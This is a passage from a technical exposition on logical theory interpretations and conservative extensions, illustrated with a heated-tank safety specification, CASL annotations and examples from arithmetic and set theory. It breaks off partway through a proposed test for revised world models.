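PVS, another proof assistant, generates the obligations during type checking. A user imports the source theory with replacements for its types and constants, and PVS turns the translated axioms into type-correctness conditions. PVS generates the same kind of obligation for an expression such as x/y, where the user has to show that y is not zero.

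### A bank account with validation

Martins, Madeira and Barbosa (2009), in *Refinement by Interpretation in a General Setting*, give a small example from software design. A bank's specification has three operations: bal returns the balance of an account, cred makes a deposit and deb makes a withdrawal. Its axioms are

- bal(cred(x, n)) = bal(x) + n
- bal(deb(x, n)) = bal(x) + (−n)

In the new version, the bank validates every transaction with an extra operation, val, which takes an account and returns an account. The translation replaces cred(x, n) with val(cred(x, n)) and treats withdrawals the same way. A signature morphism could not do this, because the new signature has no single symbol for a validated deposit. The translated deposit axiom, bal(val(cred(x, n))) = bal(x) + n, is an axiom of the new specification, and so is the translated withdrawal axiom. The sorts stay the same, so the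 other kinds of obligation are trivial.

Martins and colleagues call this "refinement by interpretation", in the same sense as Rodrigues and colleagues. They reserve "interpretation" on its own for translations that neither lose nor add consequences, a stricter usage than Farmer's.

*The Role of Logical Interpretations in Program Development* (Martins, Madeira and Barbosa, 2014) gives a later version of the example that shows why it is useful to write out the obligations. In this version, validation applies to the amount, so valid returns n if the bank approves the transaction and 0 otherwise. Under the old axiom, depositing n raises the balance by n, and the translated axiom requires the same of a validated deposit. But under the new specification's axiom, the balance rises by valid(s, i, n), where s is the state of the bank and i is the account. If an account holds 100 and the bank refuses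 a deposit of 50, the translated axiom requires a balance of 150, but the new axiom gives 100.

The paper presents this as a refinement, but with these axioms the obligation appears to fail unless valid always returns n. The difference matters to anyone who relied on the old specification's guarantee that every deposit would go through.

### An alarm wired to the wall

The tank with two sensors gives a similar test once other equipment depends on the temperature. Suppose the old tank has an alarm that, in its world model, sounds exactly when the temperature is high (Alarm ↔ High). The new tank has a core sensor and a wall sensor, and in its world model the wall is never hotter than the core. This leaves six pairs of readings and, with the heater on or off, 12 states. The installer wires the new alarm to the wall sensor, so the new axiom is Alarm ↔ WallHigh.

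One candidate translation takes "the temperature" to mean the core reading, and another takes it to mean the wall reading. Each row below stands for two states, one with the heater on and one with it off.

| Core | Wall | Alarm | Alarm ↔ CoreHigh | Alarm ↔ WallHigh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | silent | true | true |
| ok | low | silent | true | true |
| ok | ok | silent | true | true |
| high | low | silent | **false** | true |
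| high | ok | silent | **false** | true |
| high | high | sounding | true | true |

Translating High as CoreHigh does not give an interpretation, because the alarm obligation fails in the four of the 12 states where CoreHigh holds and WallHigh does not. If High is translated as WallHigh, the alarm obligation is the new axiom itself and the translations of the remaining axioms also hold, so this is an interpretation. Using CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh, to count whichever sensor is hotter, fails too, because the core is always at least as hot as the wall and the disjunction is therefore equivalent to CoreHigh.

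The failure shows a mismatch between the alarm and the core, but it does not determine how to fix it. The engineers could decide that "temperature" means the wall temperature, or they could rewire the alarm. The drawback of the first option is that the safety rule becomes ¬(WallHigh ∧ On), which allows heating while the core is high and the wall is ok. Without the alarm axiom, both readings would satisfy every obligation from the world model.

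The engineers can also keep the wall reading and write a stricter new rule, ¬(CoreHigh ∧ On). The wall can be high only if the core is high, so this rule implies the translated old one. It forbids three of the 12 states instead of one.

### A threshold that moves from 80 °C to 90 °C

When the operators raise the threshold for "high", the effect on the obligations depends on whether anyone wrote down the old threshold. Suppose someone did, using the symbol temp for the temperature in °C. The old world model then contains High ↔ temp ≥ 80, and the new one contains High ↔ temp ≥ 90. If the translation keeps every name, the new theory has to prove High ↔ temp ≥ 80. At 85 °C, temp ≥ 80 is true but High is false, so the obligation fails.

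If the threshold was never an axiom, the old and new theories are identical. Every obligation is then an axiom of the new theory, so a prover discharges it at once. Yet the old rule banned heating at 85 °C and the new one allows it. No comparison of the two theories can reveal this, because the change is in the sensor's behavior, which neither theory describes.

When the threshold is an axiom, the engineers can repair the translation by mapping High to the formula temp ≥ 80. The band from 80 °C to 90 °C counts as Ok in the new vocabulary, so they must also map Ok to Ok ∧ temp < 80. If both versions define Low as below 20 °C, all the world model's obligations hold.

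Under the corrected translation, the proof obligation for the safety rule still fails. The rule translates to ¬(temp ≥ 80 ∧ On), but the new rule bans heating only at 90 °C and above, so a tank at 85 °C with its heater on satisfies the new rule and violates the translated one. The obligation fails because the operators relaxed this requirement. They may have good reasons for the change, but they can't describe the new specification as preserving the old one.

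### Inconsistent and stronger targets

Any translation into an inconsistent theory is trivially an interpretation, even the mapping that swaps Low and High. Farmer sets this case aside in one line of the proof.

Combining specifications that are each consistent can produce an inconsistent one. An example in the Specware manual combines specifications of sets and sequences of the bits 0 and 1, and treats a set and a sequence as the same kind of collection. Order doesn't matter in a set, so the collection of 0 and 1 equals the collection of 1 and 0. But these collections are also sequences, in which order matters, so they can be equal only if 0 = 1, which contradicts an axiom about bits.

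According to the manual, no general mechanism checks such combinations for consistency, although Specware's theorem prover can find some contradictions. Code generation provides an indirect check, because the developer must first refine the specification into theories built into Specware. If those theories are consistent, relative satisfiability shows that the specification is too. For the tank, finding one state that satisfies both the new world model and the new rule is enough to show consistency.

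A consistent target can still impose requirements that the source does not. For example, suppose we use the wall reading for the tank with the wall alarm and add the requirement On → WallLow, so the heater may run only when the wall is low. All the obligations still hold, because adding an axiom never removes a theorem. But the new specification proves ¬(WallOk ∧ On), so the operators can no longer heat a tank at an ok temperature.

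In program development this freedom is intended. *Software Development by Refinement* (Pavlovic and Smith, 2003) describes each refinement as a design decision that reduces the number of possible implementations. Someone who only wants to restate a safety specification also has to rule out such additions. One way is to find a suitable translation from the new vocabulary back to the old.

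## Conservative extensions and their three definitions

Merging two controls can add a claim about the old concepts even when every proof obligation holds. Suppose the tank has a pump as well as a heater. The pump circulates the liquid, so the operators accept heating at a high temperature while the pump is running. The tank now has 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states, and the rule S is ¬(High ∧ On ∧ ¬Pump), which forbids only one of them.

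A new control panel has a single switch, Power, for both machines. The engineers map On and Pump to Power and leave the temperature symbols unchanged. The rule becomes

¬(High ∧ Power ∧ ¬Power),

which is a tautology, because no switch is on and off at once. The temperature axioms translate to themselves. Every obligation therefore holds, even if the new specification contains no rule at all.

| Heater | Pump | Position of the new switch | Old rule forbids |
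|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | nothing |
| on | on | on | nothing |
| off | on | none | nothing |
| on | off | none | high temperature |

Each row stands for three states, one for each temperature. Only six of the 12 old states are reducts of new ones. The old theory does not prove the sentence On ↔ Pump, "the heater is on exactly when the pump is on", but the new theory proves its translation, Power ↔ Power.

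If one switch really drives both machines, the new claim is true and the wiring prevents the forbidden state. But the operators lose five acceptable states, including the one in which they cool a hot tank by running the pump with the heater off. The machines might also fail separately, so the pump could stop while the heater stays on, and no sentence in the new vocabulary describes this.

### The three definitions

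Let σ be a theory morphism from an old theory T to a new theory T′. An extension, which keeps the old symbols and axioms and adds others, is the special case in which σ sends every old symbol to itself. Rabe, in *A Logical Framework Perspective on Conservativity*, gives three definitions that apply to any morphism:

- σ is **proof-theoretically conservative** if, for every old sentence φ, T proves φ whenever T′ proves σ(φ).
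- σ is **model-theoretically conservative** if every model M of T is the reduct M′|σ of some model M′ of T′.
- σ is **syntactically conservative** if it has a retraction, which is a theory morphism r from T′ back to T such that r(σ(p)) = p for every old symbol p.

An extension is proof-theoretically conservative if no sentence in the old vocabulary becomes newly provable. It is model-theoretically conservative if every model of the old theory can be expanded to a model of the extension by giving the new symbols meanings that satisfy the new axioms, while the old symbols keep theirs. A retraction replaces every new symbol with old vocabulary so that the new axioms become theorems of the old theory.

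A theory morphism turns every theorem of T into a theorem of T′. If it is also proof-theoretically conservative, a sentence is a theorem of T exactly when its translation is a theorem of T′, and logicians call such a morphism a faithful interpretation. Farmer uses the term "consequence" conservativity because he defines the property by truth in all models instead of by proofs. In propositional and first-order logic, the two definitions are equivalent.

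When σ or r maps symbols to formulas, r(σ(p)) is usually longer than p. It is then enough for T to prove that the two are equivalent.

The merged switches fail all three definitions. On ↔ Pump is newly provable, and six old states are not reducts of any new state. A retraction would have to send Power back to both On and Pump, which would be possible only if the old theory proved On ↔ Pump.

The result is more alarming when we compare the world models without the rule, because the rule itself is then among the newly provable sentences. W′ proves the rule's translation, but W does not prove the rule. As with the interlock, a requirement on the controller has become an assumption about the plant.

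### From retractions to models to proofs

A retraction guarantees model-theoretic conservativity. Suppose r is a retraction of σ, and let M be any model of T. Because r is a theory morphism from T′ to T, the reduct M|r is a model of T′. The reduct of M|r along σ gives each old symbol p the value that r(σ(p)) has in M, which is the value of p itself. So (M|r)|σ = M, and M is the reduct of a model of T′. For the tank, a retraction provides a way to compute a new state from an old one.

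Model-theoretic conservativity implies proof-theoretic conservativity if the logic is sound (it proves only what is true in every model) and complete (it proves everything that is true in every model). The argument is the same as for comorphisms. If T does not prove φ, then by completeness φ is false in some model of T. That model is the reduct of a model of T′ in which σ(φ) is false, so by soundness T′ does not prove σ(φ).

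Kutz, Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *The Distributed Ontology, Model and Specification Language (DOL)*, prove the converse for propositional logic. In the tank example, a single sentence such as High ∧ ¬On ∧ Pump describes an old state completely. If no new state has that reduct, T′ proves the translation of the sentence's negation, but T does not prove the negation because the state is one of its models. Every missing state therefore produces a newly provable sentence. For theories with infinitely many symbols, Kutz and colleagues use the compactness theorem, which says that any consequence of infinitely many sentences follows from finitely many of them.

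A conservative extension of a finite propositional theory also has a retraction. We can build one by choosing, for each old state, a new state that extends it, and then replacing each new symbol with the disjunction of the old states whose chosen new state makes that symbol true. All three definitions are therefore equivalent for extensions of the tank.

In richer logics, the three definitions can disagree. Rabe argues that syntactic conservativity is the strongest reasonable definition and proof-theoretic conservativity the weakest. A retraction proves conservativity in the logic's own syntax. When proof-theoretic conservativity fails, the counterexample can be written in that syntax too, as with On ↔ Pump. An engineer can show a retraction or a counterexample to a colleague, who can check it without surveying all the models.

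### A way back from two sensors to one

The interpretation that uses the hotter of two sensors translates High as CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh, Low as CoreLow ∧ WallLow, and Ok as neither High nor Low. It has a retraction. We can translate back by assuming that the sensors always agree, so both CoreHigh and WallHigh become High, and the low and ok readings are treated in the same way.

High then comes back as High ∨ High, which is equivalent to High. Low comes back as Low ∧ Low, and Ok comes back as ¬High ∧ ¬Low, which is equivalent to Ok under the old axioms. The new axioms, that each sensor gives exactly one reading, become the old temperature axioms, and the new rule ¬((CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh) ∧ On) becomes the old rule. So this change of vocabulary adds no claim about the old tank.

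Suppose the engineers add the requirement On → WallLow, so that the heater may run only when the wall is low. Our retraction fails because it turns this requirement into On → Low, which the old theory doesn't prove. Another retraction succeeds by treating the wall as always low. It maps the core symbols to the temperature symbols, WallLow to a tautology, and WallOk and WallHigh to a contradiction. The added requirement then becomes trivially true, and every old symbol still returns to itself.

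The stricter version is therefore also conservative. Heating at an ok temperature is still possible, as long as the core is ok and the wall is low. But the engineers have banned heating whenever both sensors read ok, which the operators may consider a serious restriction. No sentence in the old vocabulary expresses this restriction, because that vocabulary does not distinguish the core from the wall.

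The result also depends on the mapping. As the previous section showed, the same requirement bans heating at an ok temperature under the wall reading, so the new version is not conservative.

### Natural numbers with and without addition

The best-known example that separates the proof-theoretic and model-theoretic definitions comes from arithmetic. Hutter (1999), in *Some Remarks on the Annotation %cons*, takes it from the logician Paulo Veloso, to warn people building tools for the specification language CASL. The old theory describes the natural numbers with only 0, the successor function s (which gives the next number) and <. Its axioms hold for all x, y and z:

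- y = 0, or y = s(x) for some x
- x < s(y) ↔ (x < y ∨ x = y)
- ¬(x < 0)
- x < y ∨ x = y ∨ y < x
- x < y → ¬(y < x)
- (x < y ∧ y < z) → x < z

The new theory adds a symbol + and three axioms:

- 0 + y = y
- s(x) + y = s(x + y)
- y < s(x) + y

This extension is proof-theoretically conservative. As Hutter explains under the heading *What is the problem?*, the old theory is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence in its small vocabulary. Suppose the new theory proved a sentence φ in that vocabulary that the old theory did not prove. The old theory would then prove ¬φ, so the new theory would prove both φ and ¬φ. But the ordinary numbers with ordinary addition satisfy all nine axioms, so the new theory is consistent and there is no such φ.

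The extension is not model-theoretically conservative, because the old theory has models other than the ordinary numbers. One of them consists of 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by a complete copy of the integers:

0, 1, 2, …   …, c(−2), c(−1), c(0), c(1), c(2), …

Every c(k) is greater than every ordinary number, and the successor of c(k) is c(k + 1). This structure satisfies the six old axioms. In particular, every element except 0 is the successor of another element.

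No function on this structure satisfies the axioms for +. Suppose one did, and consider c(0) + c(0).

1. Since c(0) is a successor, the axiom y < s(x) + y makes the sum greater than c(0). It must therefore be c(m) for some positive whole number m.
2. By the axiom s(x) + y = s(x + y), moving the left-hand number down one place moves the sum down one place. So c(−1) + c(0) = c(m − 1).
3. After m such moves, c(−m) + c(0) = c(0).
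4. But c(−m) is also a successor, so c(−m) + c(0) has to be greater than c(0), which is a contradiction.

This argument depends on the axiom y < s(x) + y. Without it, we could let x + y = x whenever x is one of the c(k), and the other two axioms would hold. Hutter notes that y < s(x) + y would be derivable from the rest if the old theory had an induction axiom, but it doesn't have one.

Conservativity also depends on the exact form of the old axioms. The second axiom uses ↔, following Kutz and colleagues, whereas Hutter's version has only →. With the weaker form, a structure whose only element is 0, with s(0) = 0, satisfies all the old axioms. The new theory proves 0 < s(0), which is false in that structure, so the extension would not be conservative under any of the definitions.

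The two definitions give different results because the old vocabulary cannot express what addition excludes. The ordinary numbers and the larger structure satisfy exactly the same sentences in that vocabulary, so no such sentence can exclude one structure without excluding the other.

Kutz and colleagues give a more practical example about web services. The old theory requires each service to have a provider, an input and an output. The new theory introduces two disjoint classes, integers and arrays, and requires each service to have an input from each. An old model in which some service has exactly one input does not expand, because the service now needs two. Kutz and colleagues write both theories in ALC, a logic for describing classes of things without counting their members or relations. No ALC sentence expresses "at least two inputs", so the extension is proof-theoretically conservative.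 The extension is not proof-theoretically conservative in the richer logic SROIQ, because a SROIQ sentence can express that condition.

Similarly, if a specification language can't express how many pumps a plant has, the proof-theoretic check would pass a new version that requires a second backup pump, even though a plant with only one backup pump would no longer satisfy the specification.

### Naming and defining

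"Overwriting" a theory in a proof assistant means replacing it with an extension so that every reference to the old theory becomes a reference to the new one. Farmer counts this as safe exactly when the extension is model-theoretically conservative. Such an extension preserves both the models and the consequences of the old theory. Nearly all the systems that restricted overwriting already used this standard. One exception was the Boyer–Moore theorem prover, which let users add record-like datatypes that, according to Farmer, met only the weaker standard of preserving consequences.

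He describes two kinds of extension that are always safe. A **nominal extension** names something known to exist. It adds new constants c₁, …, cₘ and a single axiom A(c₁, …, cₘ), on condition that the old theory proves

∃x₁ … ∃xₘ A(x₁, …, xₘ).

Every model of the old theory contains individuals that satisfy A, and naming them gives a model of the new theory. For example, suppose a theory of a plant with many tanks proves that at least one heater is always off. The engineers may then add a constant, spare, with the axiom ¬On(spare). If the old theory does not prove this, the axiom adds the claim that at least one heater is always off, although it appears only to name one.

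The old theory has to prove the existence claim. Farmer's general definition has the symbol for the new theory here, apparently by mistake, since his own example uses the old one. The new theory could always prove the claim, because ¬On(spare) implies that some heater is off.

A **definitional extension**, such as a mediator in Specware, requires the old theory to prove that exactly one choice of individuals satisfies A. Every old model then expands in only one way. *Morita Equivalence* (2015) states that every formula with new symbols is equivalent, in the extended theory, to one without them. If the old plant theory proves that exactly one tank is unheated, High(spare) is equivalent to ∃t (¬On(t) ∧ High(t)), "some unheated tank is high". If two tanks are unheated and only one is high, the truth of High(spare) depends on which tank gets the name, and no old sentence determines which one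 does.

A nominal extension need not have a retraction. If the old vocabulary has no term for an unheated tank, a translation back has no term to map *spare* to. Adding a sort of pairs is a similar case. Every old model expands to include the sort, because one can always form the pairs, but there is no translation back because Farmer's first-order translations can't build it.

Rabe explains the gap in terms of choice. Model-theoretic conservativity requires only that each old model have some expansion, whereas a retraction must describe a particular one. Some logics have an operator that picks an object with a given property whenever one exists. If the language that describes the models has such an operator, it can define a function that selects an expansion for every old model.

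By Farmer's Model Conservative Verification Theorem, an extension is model-theoretically conservative if it has a retraction, meaning an interpretation of the extended theory in the old one that leaves every old sort and constant unchanged. The engineers can therefore check for additions with the same proof obligations they use to check for losses. The old axioms translate to themselves, so the engineers only have to deal with the new symbols and axioms.

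Suppose the plant's specification gains a function round for sensor readings, with the axiom round(round(x)) = round(x). If we interpret round(x) as x, the axiom becomes x = x. This interpretation does not describe rounding, but it proves that the axiom adds nothing about the readings themselves. Farmer similarly shows that adding vectors to a theory of numbers is conservative by interpreting the vectors as the numbers themselves, which form a one-dimensional vector space.

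Such a proof is reusable. Farmer shows that if an extension of an abstract theory is model-theoretically conservative, so is every copy of the extension obtained by interpreting the abstract theory in a more concrete one. A proof for round over an arbitrary sort therefore also applies to round over temperatures, pressures or valve positions.

If each version of a specification is conservative over the one before, the last is conservative over the first. However, the last can be conservative over the first even when a step between them is not conservative. Suppose the second version of the tank adds two symbols, Alarm and Siren, with no axioms, and the third adds the axiom Alarm ↔ Siren. The third version is conservative over the original, because any state of the original tank expands to one in which both devices are silent. It is not conservative over the second version, which allowed one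 device to sound without the other. Engineers who compare each version only with the original would miss this new constraint.

### The annotations %cons and %def in CASL

The Common Framework Initiative (CoFI), which designed CASL, wanted authors to be able to protect a specification that others build on. CoFI's *Rôle of conservative extension* (1997) gives the example of a specification of lists with a counting function. The specification has to refer to the natural numbers but should not change them. By declaring the extension conservative, the author states this intention and takes on the obligation to prove that the extension is conservative. The declaration is inappropriate for a refinement, which is meant to rule out some of the old models.

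CoFI's language summary (1998) adopts the model-theoretic definition. Hutter had expected the proof-theoretic definition to be easier for tools to support, but changed his mind while writing his note. He gives two reasons in its second part, CoFI's *What are the consequences for CASL?* (1999). The model-theoretic definition does not depend on the underlying logic, which matters because tools translate CASL into several logics. It is also closer to the intended idea, since the weakness of a particular logic does not affect whether an extension counts as conservative.

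The proof-theoretic definition would not have been easier to check, because it concerns infinitely many sentences and Hutter could not reduce it to a simple property of the axioms. He knew of no uniform method for checking the model-theoretic definition either, and compared the switch to "curing one evil with an even worse evil". The practical advantage of the model-theoretic definition is that for some kinds of extension, such as functions defined by an algorithm, the check reduces to proving an ordinary theorem.

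CASL has three annotations for these claims, and *casl syntax* defines them in terms of models. The annotation %cons marks the claim that every model of the original specification expands to a model of the extension, and %def marks the claim that it does so in exactly one way. For an extension without new symbols, %implies marks the claim that the models stay the same, which means the added sentences already followed from the original specification.

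The following table shows how %cons and %def apply when the engineers add a symbol Alarm to the original tank, which has six states and no safety rule.

| Axioms for Alarm | Expansions of each old state | %cons | %def |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Two | true | false |
| High → Alarm | One if the temperature is high, otherwise two | true | false |
| Alarm ↔ High | One | true | true |
| High → Alarm and Alarm → ¬On | None if the temperature is high and the heater is on | false | false |

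The last row describes an alarm that sounds at high temperature and cuts the heater. Neither axiom mentions both High and On, but together they imply ¬(High ∧ On). If the old theory already contained that rule, the same two axioms would be conservative, because sending Alarm to High would give a retraction. The added axioms alone therefore don't determine whether an extension is conservative. Kutz and colleagues give another example, in which adding "every bird is an animal" and "every animal is living" is conservative if and only if the old theory contains "every bird is living".

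The annotations do not change a specification's meaning. If an author writes %cons before the axioms in the last row, the claim is false, but the specification has the same models as without the annotation. The error stays hidden until someone tries to prove the claim. DOL, a later language that combines specifications from different logics, keeps %cons for the model-theoretic claim and adds %ccons for the weaker claim about consequences.

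No algorithm can decide conservativity in general, but authors can use only forms of extension that guarantee it. CoFI's *Syntactical Schemes for Conservative and Definitional Extensions* (1999) notes that users of higher-order logic rely heavily on such forms, and that a tool can then discharge the proof obligation automatically.

Proving this guarantee for a working system can be difficult. Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, lets users define one constant separately for different types, so a new definition may affect the meaning of older symbols that depend on the constant. Kunčar and Popescu proved that Isabelle/HOL's definitions are proof-theoretically conservative over its initial theory. *Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021) establishes the model-theoretic result that when a user extends an Isabelle/HOL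 theory with type definitions or constant specifications, the symbols that do not depend on the update can keep their old interpretation.

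## When two theories say the same thing

A retraction returns every old symbol to itself, so old sentences keep their meaning when translated into the new theory and back. A new sentence can lose its meaning when translated into the old theory and back. In the tank with two sensors, the retraction that treats the sensors as always agreeing sends CoreHigh to High. Translating High forward again gives CoreHigh ∨ WallHigh, which is also true when only WallHigh is true. Logicians have defined several relations between theories, which differ in how much such a round trip must preserve.

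### From interpretation to equivalence

For two theories T and T′, the main relations are, roughly from weakest to strongest:

- An **interpretation** of T in T′ turns every theorem of T into a theorem of T′.
- A **faithful interpretation** also turns every non-theorem of T into a non-theorem of T′.
- T and T′ are **mutually interpretable** if each has an interpretation in the other.
- T and T′ are **bi-interpretable** if some pair of interpretations, applied one after the other, turns every model of either theory into a copy of itself, and each theory has a formula that matches the individuals with their counterparts in the copy.
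- T and T′ are **definitionally equivalent** if the round trip returns exactly the same model, not just a copy.

Friedman and Visser (2025), in *When Bi-interpretability Implies Synonymy*, give another description of definitional equivalence, in which one theory is a definitional extension of both T and T′. Suppose we drop the symbol Ok from the tank's world model W and keep only the axiom ¬(Low ∧ High). The smaller theory still has six models. Adding Ok back, defined as ¬Low ∧ ¬High, gives W, so the two theories are definitionally equivalent.

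The theories of strict and non-strict orders are a first-order example. One specification might compare temperatures with < and another with ≤. Translating x < y into the second theory gives x ≤ y ∧ x ≠ y, and translating that back gives (x < y ∨ x = y) ∧ x ≠ y. This is equivalent to x < y because the axioms for < rule out x < x.

The ordering of the list is only rough because a faithful interpretation can exist without an interpretation in the other direction. *Variations on a Visserian Theme* (Enayat, 2017) gives an example with Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers, and ACA₀, which adds sets of numbers to it. ACA₀ is a conservative extension of PA, so leaving every sentence of PA unchanged is a faithful interpretation of PA in ACA₀. But PA does not interpret ACA₀. If it did, PA could prove the translations of ACA₀'s finitely many axioms using only finitely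 many of its own. PA proves that each finite set of its axioms is consistent, so it could also prove that ACA₀ is consistent, and therefore that PA is. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if PA is consistent.

The example also shows that an interpretation establishes more than relative consistency. If PA is consistent, so is ACA₀, because a conservative extension cannot prove a new contradiction. Incurvati and Löwe explain in *Restrictiveness relative to notions of interpretation* that interpretations preserve other features of a theory too, so comparing theories by consistency alone does not settle whether one interprets the other.

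### One switch and two

Interpretations can exist in both directions between plainly different theories. For example, a theory with the single symbol On and no axioms has two models, while one with the symbols Main and Backup and no axioms has four.

One translation maps On to Main, and the other maps both Main and Backup to On. Neither theory has axioms whose translations must be proved, so both translations are interpretations. But translating Backup to On and back gives Main, and the two-switch theory does not prove Backup ↔ Main.

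No other mapping would work either. Up to equivalence, the one-switch theory has only four sentences: On, ¬On, a tautology and a contradiction. The two-switch theory has 2⁴ = 16, one for each set of its four models. Any translation from the two-switch theory into the one-switch theory must therefore map some inequivalent sentences to equivalent ones, and no translation back can separate them.

The missing condition is that translating a sentence there and back returns an equivalent sentence. If σ translates from T to T′ and τ translates from T′ to T, then for every sentence φ of T and every sentence ψ of T′,

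- T proves τ(σ(φ)) ↔ φ, and
- T′ proves σ(τ(ψ)) ↔ ψ.

Friend, Khaled and colleagues (2018), in *Distances Between Formal Theories*, define definitional equivalence by this condition, applied to formulas with free variables as well as sentences. They show that it makes both translations faithful, because if T′ proves σ(φ), then T proves τ(σ(φ)) and hence φ. If the condition is required only for sentences, it is weaker than bi-interpretability, and Friedman and Visser call the resulting relation sentential congruence.

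Mutual interpretability, by contrast, certifies little more than that both theories are consistent or neither is. In propositional logic, one can interpret any consistent theory in any other by picking one of its models and replacing each symbol with a tautology if it is true there and with a contradiction if it is false. Every theorem then becomes a tautology. For consistent theories with finitely many propositional symbols, the relations come down to counting models:

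| Relation | What it certifies | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation of T in T′ | T′ keeps every consequence of T | always |
| Faithful interpretation of T in T′ | T′ also adds no consequence in T's vocabulary | T′ has at least as many models as T |
| Mutual interpretability | both theories are consistent or neither is | always |
| Bi-interpretability | every sentence returns to an equivalent one | equal numbers of models |
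| Definitional equivalence | both theories describe the same models | equal numbers of models |

The last two relations coincide here because a propositional model has no individuals to copy. The tank theory is definitionally equivalent to a theory of a six-sided die because both have six models, so an equivalence proof can succeed even when two specifications describe different things.

Richer theories can also be mutually interpretable without being the same. *Tightness and solidity in fragments of Peano Arithmetic* (2025) cites the well-known case of set theory with and without the axiom of choice and the generalised continuum hypothesis. The two theories interpret each other but are not bi-interpretable. According to *Bi-interpretation in weak set theories* (2020), going from a model of one theory to a model of the other and back, when the theories are mutually interpretable, may produce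 a model that does not even satisfy the same sentences as the original.

One might hope that faithful interpretations in both directions would be enough. For finite propositional theories they are, since each theory then has at least as many models as the other. Barrett and Halvorson (2022), in *Mutual Translatability, Equivalence, and the Structure of Theories*, give a counterexample with infinitely many symbols. In terms of switches, it compares two panels:

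- Panel P has switches p₀, p₁, p₂, … and no axioms.
- Panel Q has switches q₀, q₁, q₂, … and an axiom q₀ → qᵢ for every i, so that q₀ is a master switch that turns on all the others.

Sending each pᵢ to qᵢ₊₁ is a faithful interpretation of P in Q, because any setting of P can occur on Q while the master switch is off. Sending each qᵢ to p₀ ∨ pᵢ is a faithful interpretation in the other direction, with p₀ as the master switch. Yet the panels are not equivalent, because the single sentence q₀ fixes every switch on Q, while no consistent sentence fixes every switch on P. A sentence mentions only finitely many switches and leaves the rest free.

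Barrett and Halvorson also show that if the signatures of T and T′ have no symbols in common, the theories are definitionally equivalent exactly when there is a faithful translation from T to T′ under which every formula of T′ is equivalent to the translation of some formula of T. The translation from one sensor to two is faithful, but no formula of the one-sensor theory has a translation equivalent to CoreHigh.

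### A copy or the same model

Chen and Meadows (2025), in *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-interpretability Apart*, separate the two strongest relations with a small example. The axioms of the first theory require only that there are infinitely many objects. The second theory has the same axioms, plus a name, c, for one of the objects.

These theories are bi-interpretable but not definitionally equivalent. To be definitionally equivalent, the theory without a name would have to define one particular object. It can't, because it has no symbols except =, and swapping any two objects doesn't change the truth of a formula. For the bi-interpretation, we remove the name by discarding the object c, which leaves infinitely many others. We add the name by representing objects as triples. A triple (x, y, y) represents x, and all triples whose last two entries differ together represent one extra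 object, which we name c. Adding an object this way and then discarding it gives a copy of the original structure.

Chen and Meadows argue that, for most mathematical purposes, bi-interpretability is convincing evidence that two theories are informally equivalent. Bi-interpretable theories are often definitionally equivalent too. Friedman and Visser prove that this holds if the theories can encode finite sequences of their objects and the translations represent each object by a single object and leave equality unchanged.

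Friedman and Visser note that even when two theories are definitionally equivalent, one may have a computable model, whose relations a program can decide, while the other has none. Someone who wants to run a world model as a program might therefore prefer one theory to the other.

### Arithmetic and finite sets

Peano arithmetic (PA) and the theory of finite sets are equivalent, though their vocabularies are quite different. PA has addition and multiplication, while the set theory has only membership, ∈. The set theory is ZF, the standard axioms without choice, with the axiom of infinity replaced by its negation.

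Wilhelm Ackermann found a way to read numbers as sets. In his scheme, m is a member of n if 2ᵐ appears when n is written as a sum of distinct powers of 2. For example, 11 = 2⁰ + 2¹ + 2³, so 11 stands for the set {0, 1, 3}. In the other direction, John von Neumann represented each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so 0 is the empty set and 3 is {0, 1, 2}.

The round trip that starts from arithmetic returns different numbers. The empty set has the code 0, and {0} has the code 2⁰ = 1. The set that represents 2 contains the sets with codes 0 and 1, so its code is 2⁰ + 2¹ = 3. The set that represents 3 contains the sets with codes 0, 1 and 3, so its code is 2⁰ + 2¹ + 2³ = 11. The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 come back as 0, 1, 3, 11. These codes form a copy of the original numbers, and PA can define the function that matches each number to its code, as bi-interpretability requires.

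The round trip that starts from sets works only with an extra axiom, transitive containment. As *On interpretations of bounded arithmetic and bounded set theory* (Pettigrew, 2008) states it, this axiom requires every set to be a subset of a transitive set, which is a set that contains every member of its members. Under Ackermann's reading, PA proves the axiom. The members of n are all smaller than n, so they belong to the set {0, …, n − 1}, which is transitive because every number's members are smaller than the number itself.

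The axioms of finite set theory do not prove that the members of any set, their members, and so on all fit into a single set, because this fails in some models of the axioms. Ackermann's translation of the statement is provable in arithmetic, so the translation is an interpretation but not a faithful one. Freire (2019) describes the round trip as losing information. Other codings have the same problem. Enayat cites a theorem, proved with James Schmerl and Visser, which implies that no pair of interpretations between the weaker set theory and arithmetic returns every sentence of that set theory to an equivalent one.

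With the axiom added, PA and finite set theory are bi-interpretable and in fact definitionally equivalent. Kaye and Wong (2007), in *On Interpretations of Arithmetic and Set Theory*, worked out the details, stressed that the axiom is necessary, and corrected errors in the earlier literature.

### What a revised world model should preserve

If W′ improves on W, the two should usually not be equivalent. W′ may draw finer distinctions, as when two sensors replace one and six states become 18. It may also contain new facts about the old concepts. Suppose the tank moves to a heated hall, where its temperature is never low. W′ now proves ¬Low, which W left open, so the interpretation of W in W′ is not even faithful. And if W′ corrects a mistake in W, some theorems of W should no longer be provable in W′.

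Friend and colleagues measure how far two theories are from definitional equivalence by counting the concepts that separate them. In physics, classical and relativistic kinematics differ by one concept, a class of observers at absolute rest. Requiring a revised theory to be equivalent to the original would have ruled out the change from classical to relativistic kinematics.

Equivalence would not guarantee a good revision either. Adding the axiom On to W gives one theory, and adding ¬On gives another. The translation that sends On to ¬On makes them definitionally equivalent, although no tank satisfies both. For this reason, *Are Newtonian Gravitation and Geometrized Newtonian Gravitation Theoretically Equivalent?* (2014) requires equivalent physical theories to be empirically equivalent as well as translatable into each other. Two conflicting theories cannot be equivalent in this way if they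 extend certain strong theories in the same language. Visser proved that two extensions of PA in its own language are bi-interpretable only if they have the same theorems, and Enayat proved the same for ZF.

### A three-part test

The definitions suggest a weaker test, although it is not a published standard. The engineers choose a translation σ from the old vocabulary to the new and write two lists. One contains the facts of W that the safety specification S relies on. The other contains questions that W leaves open and that ought to stay open. The revision passes if:

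1. W′ proves σ(φ) for every fact φ on the list;
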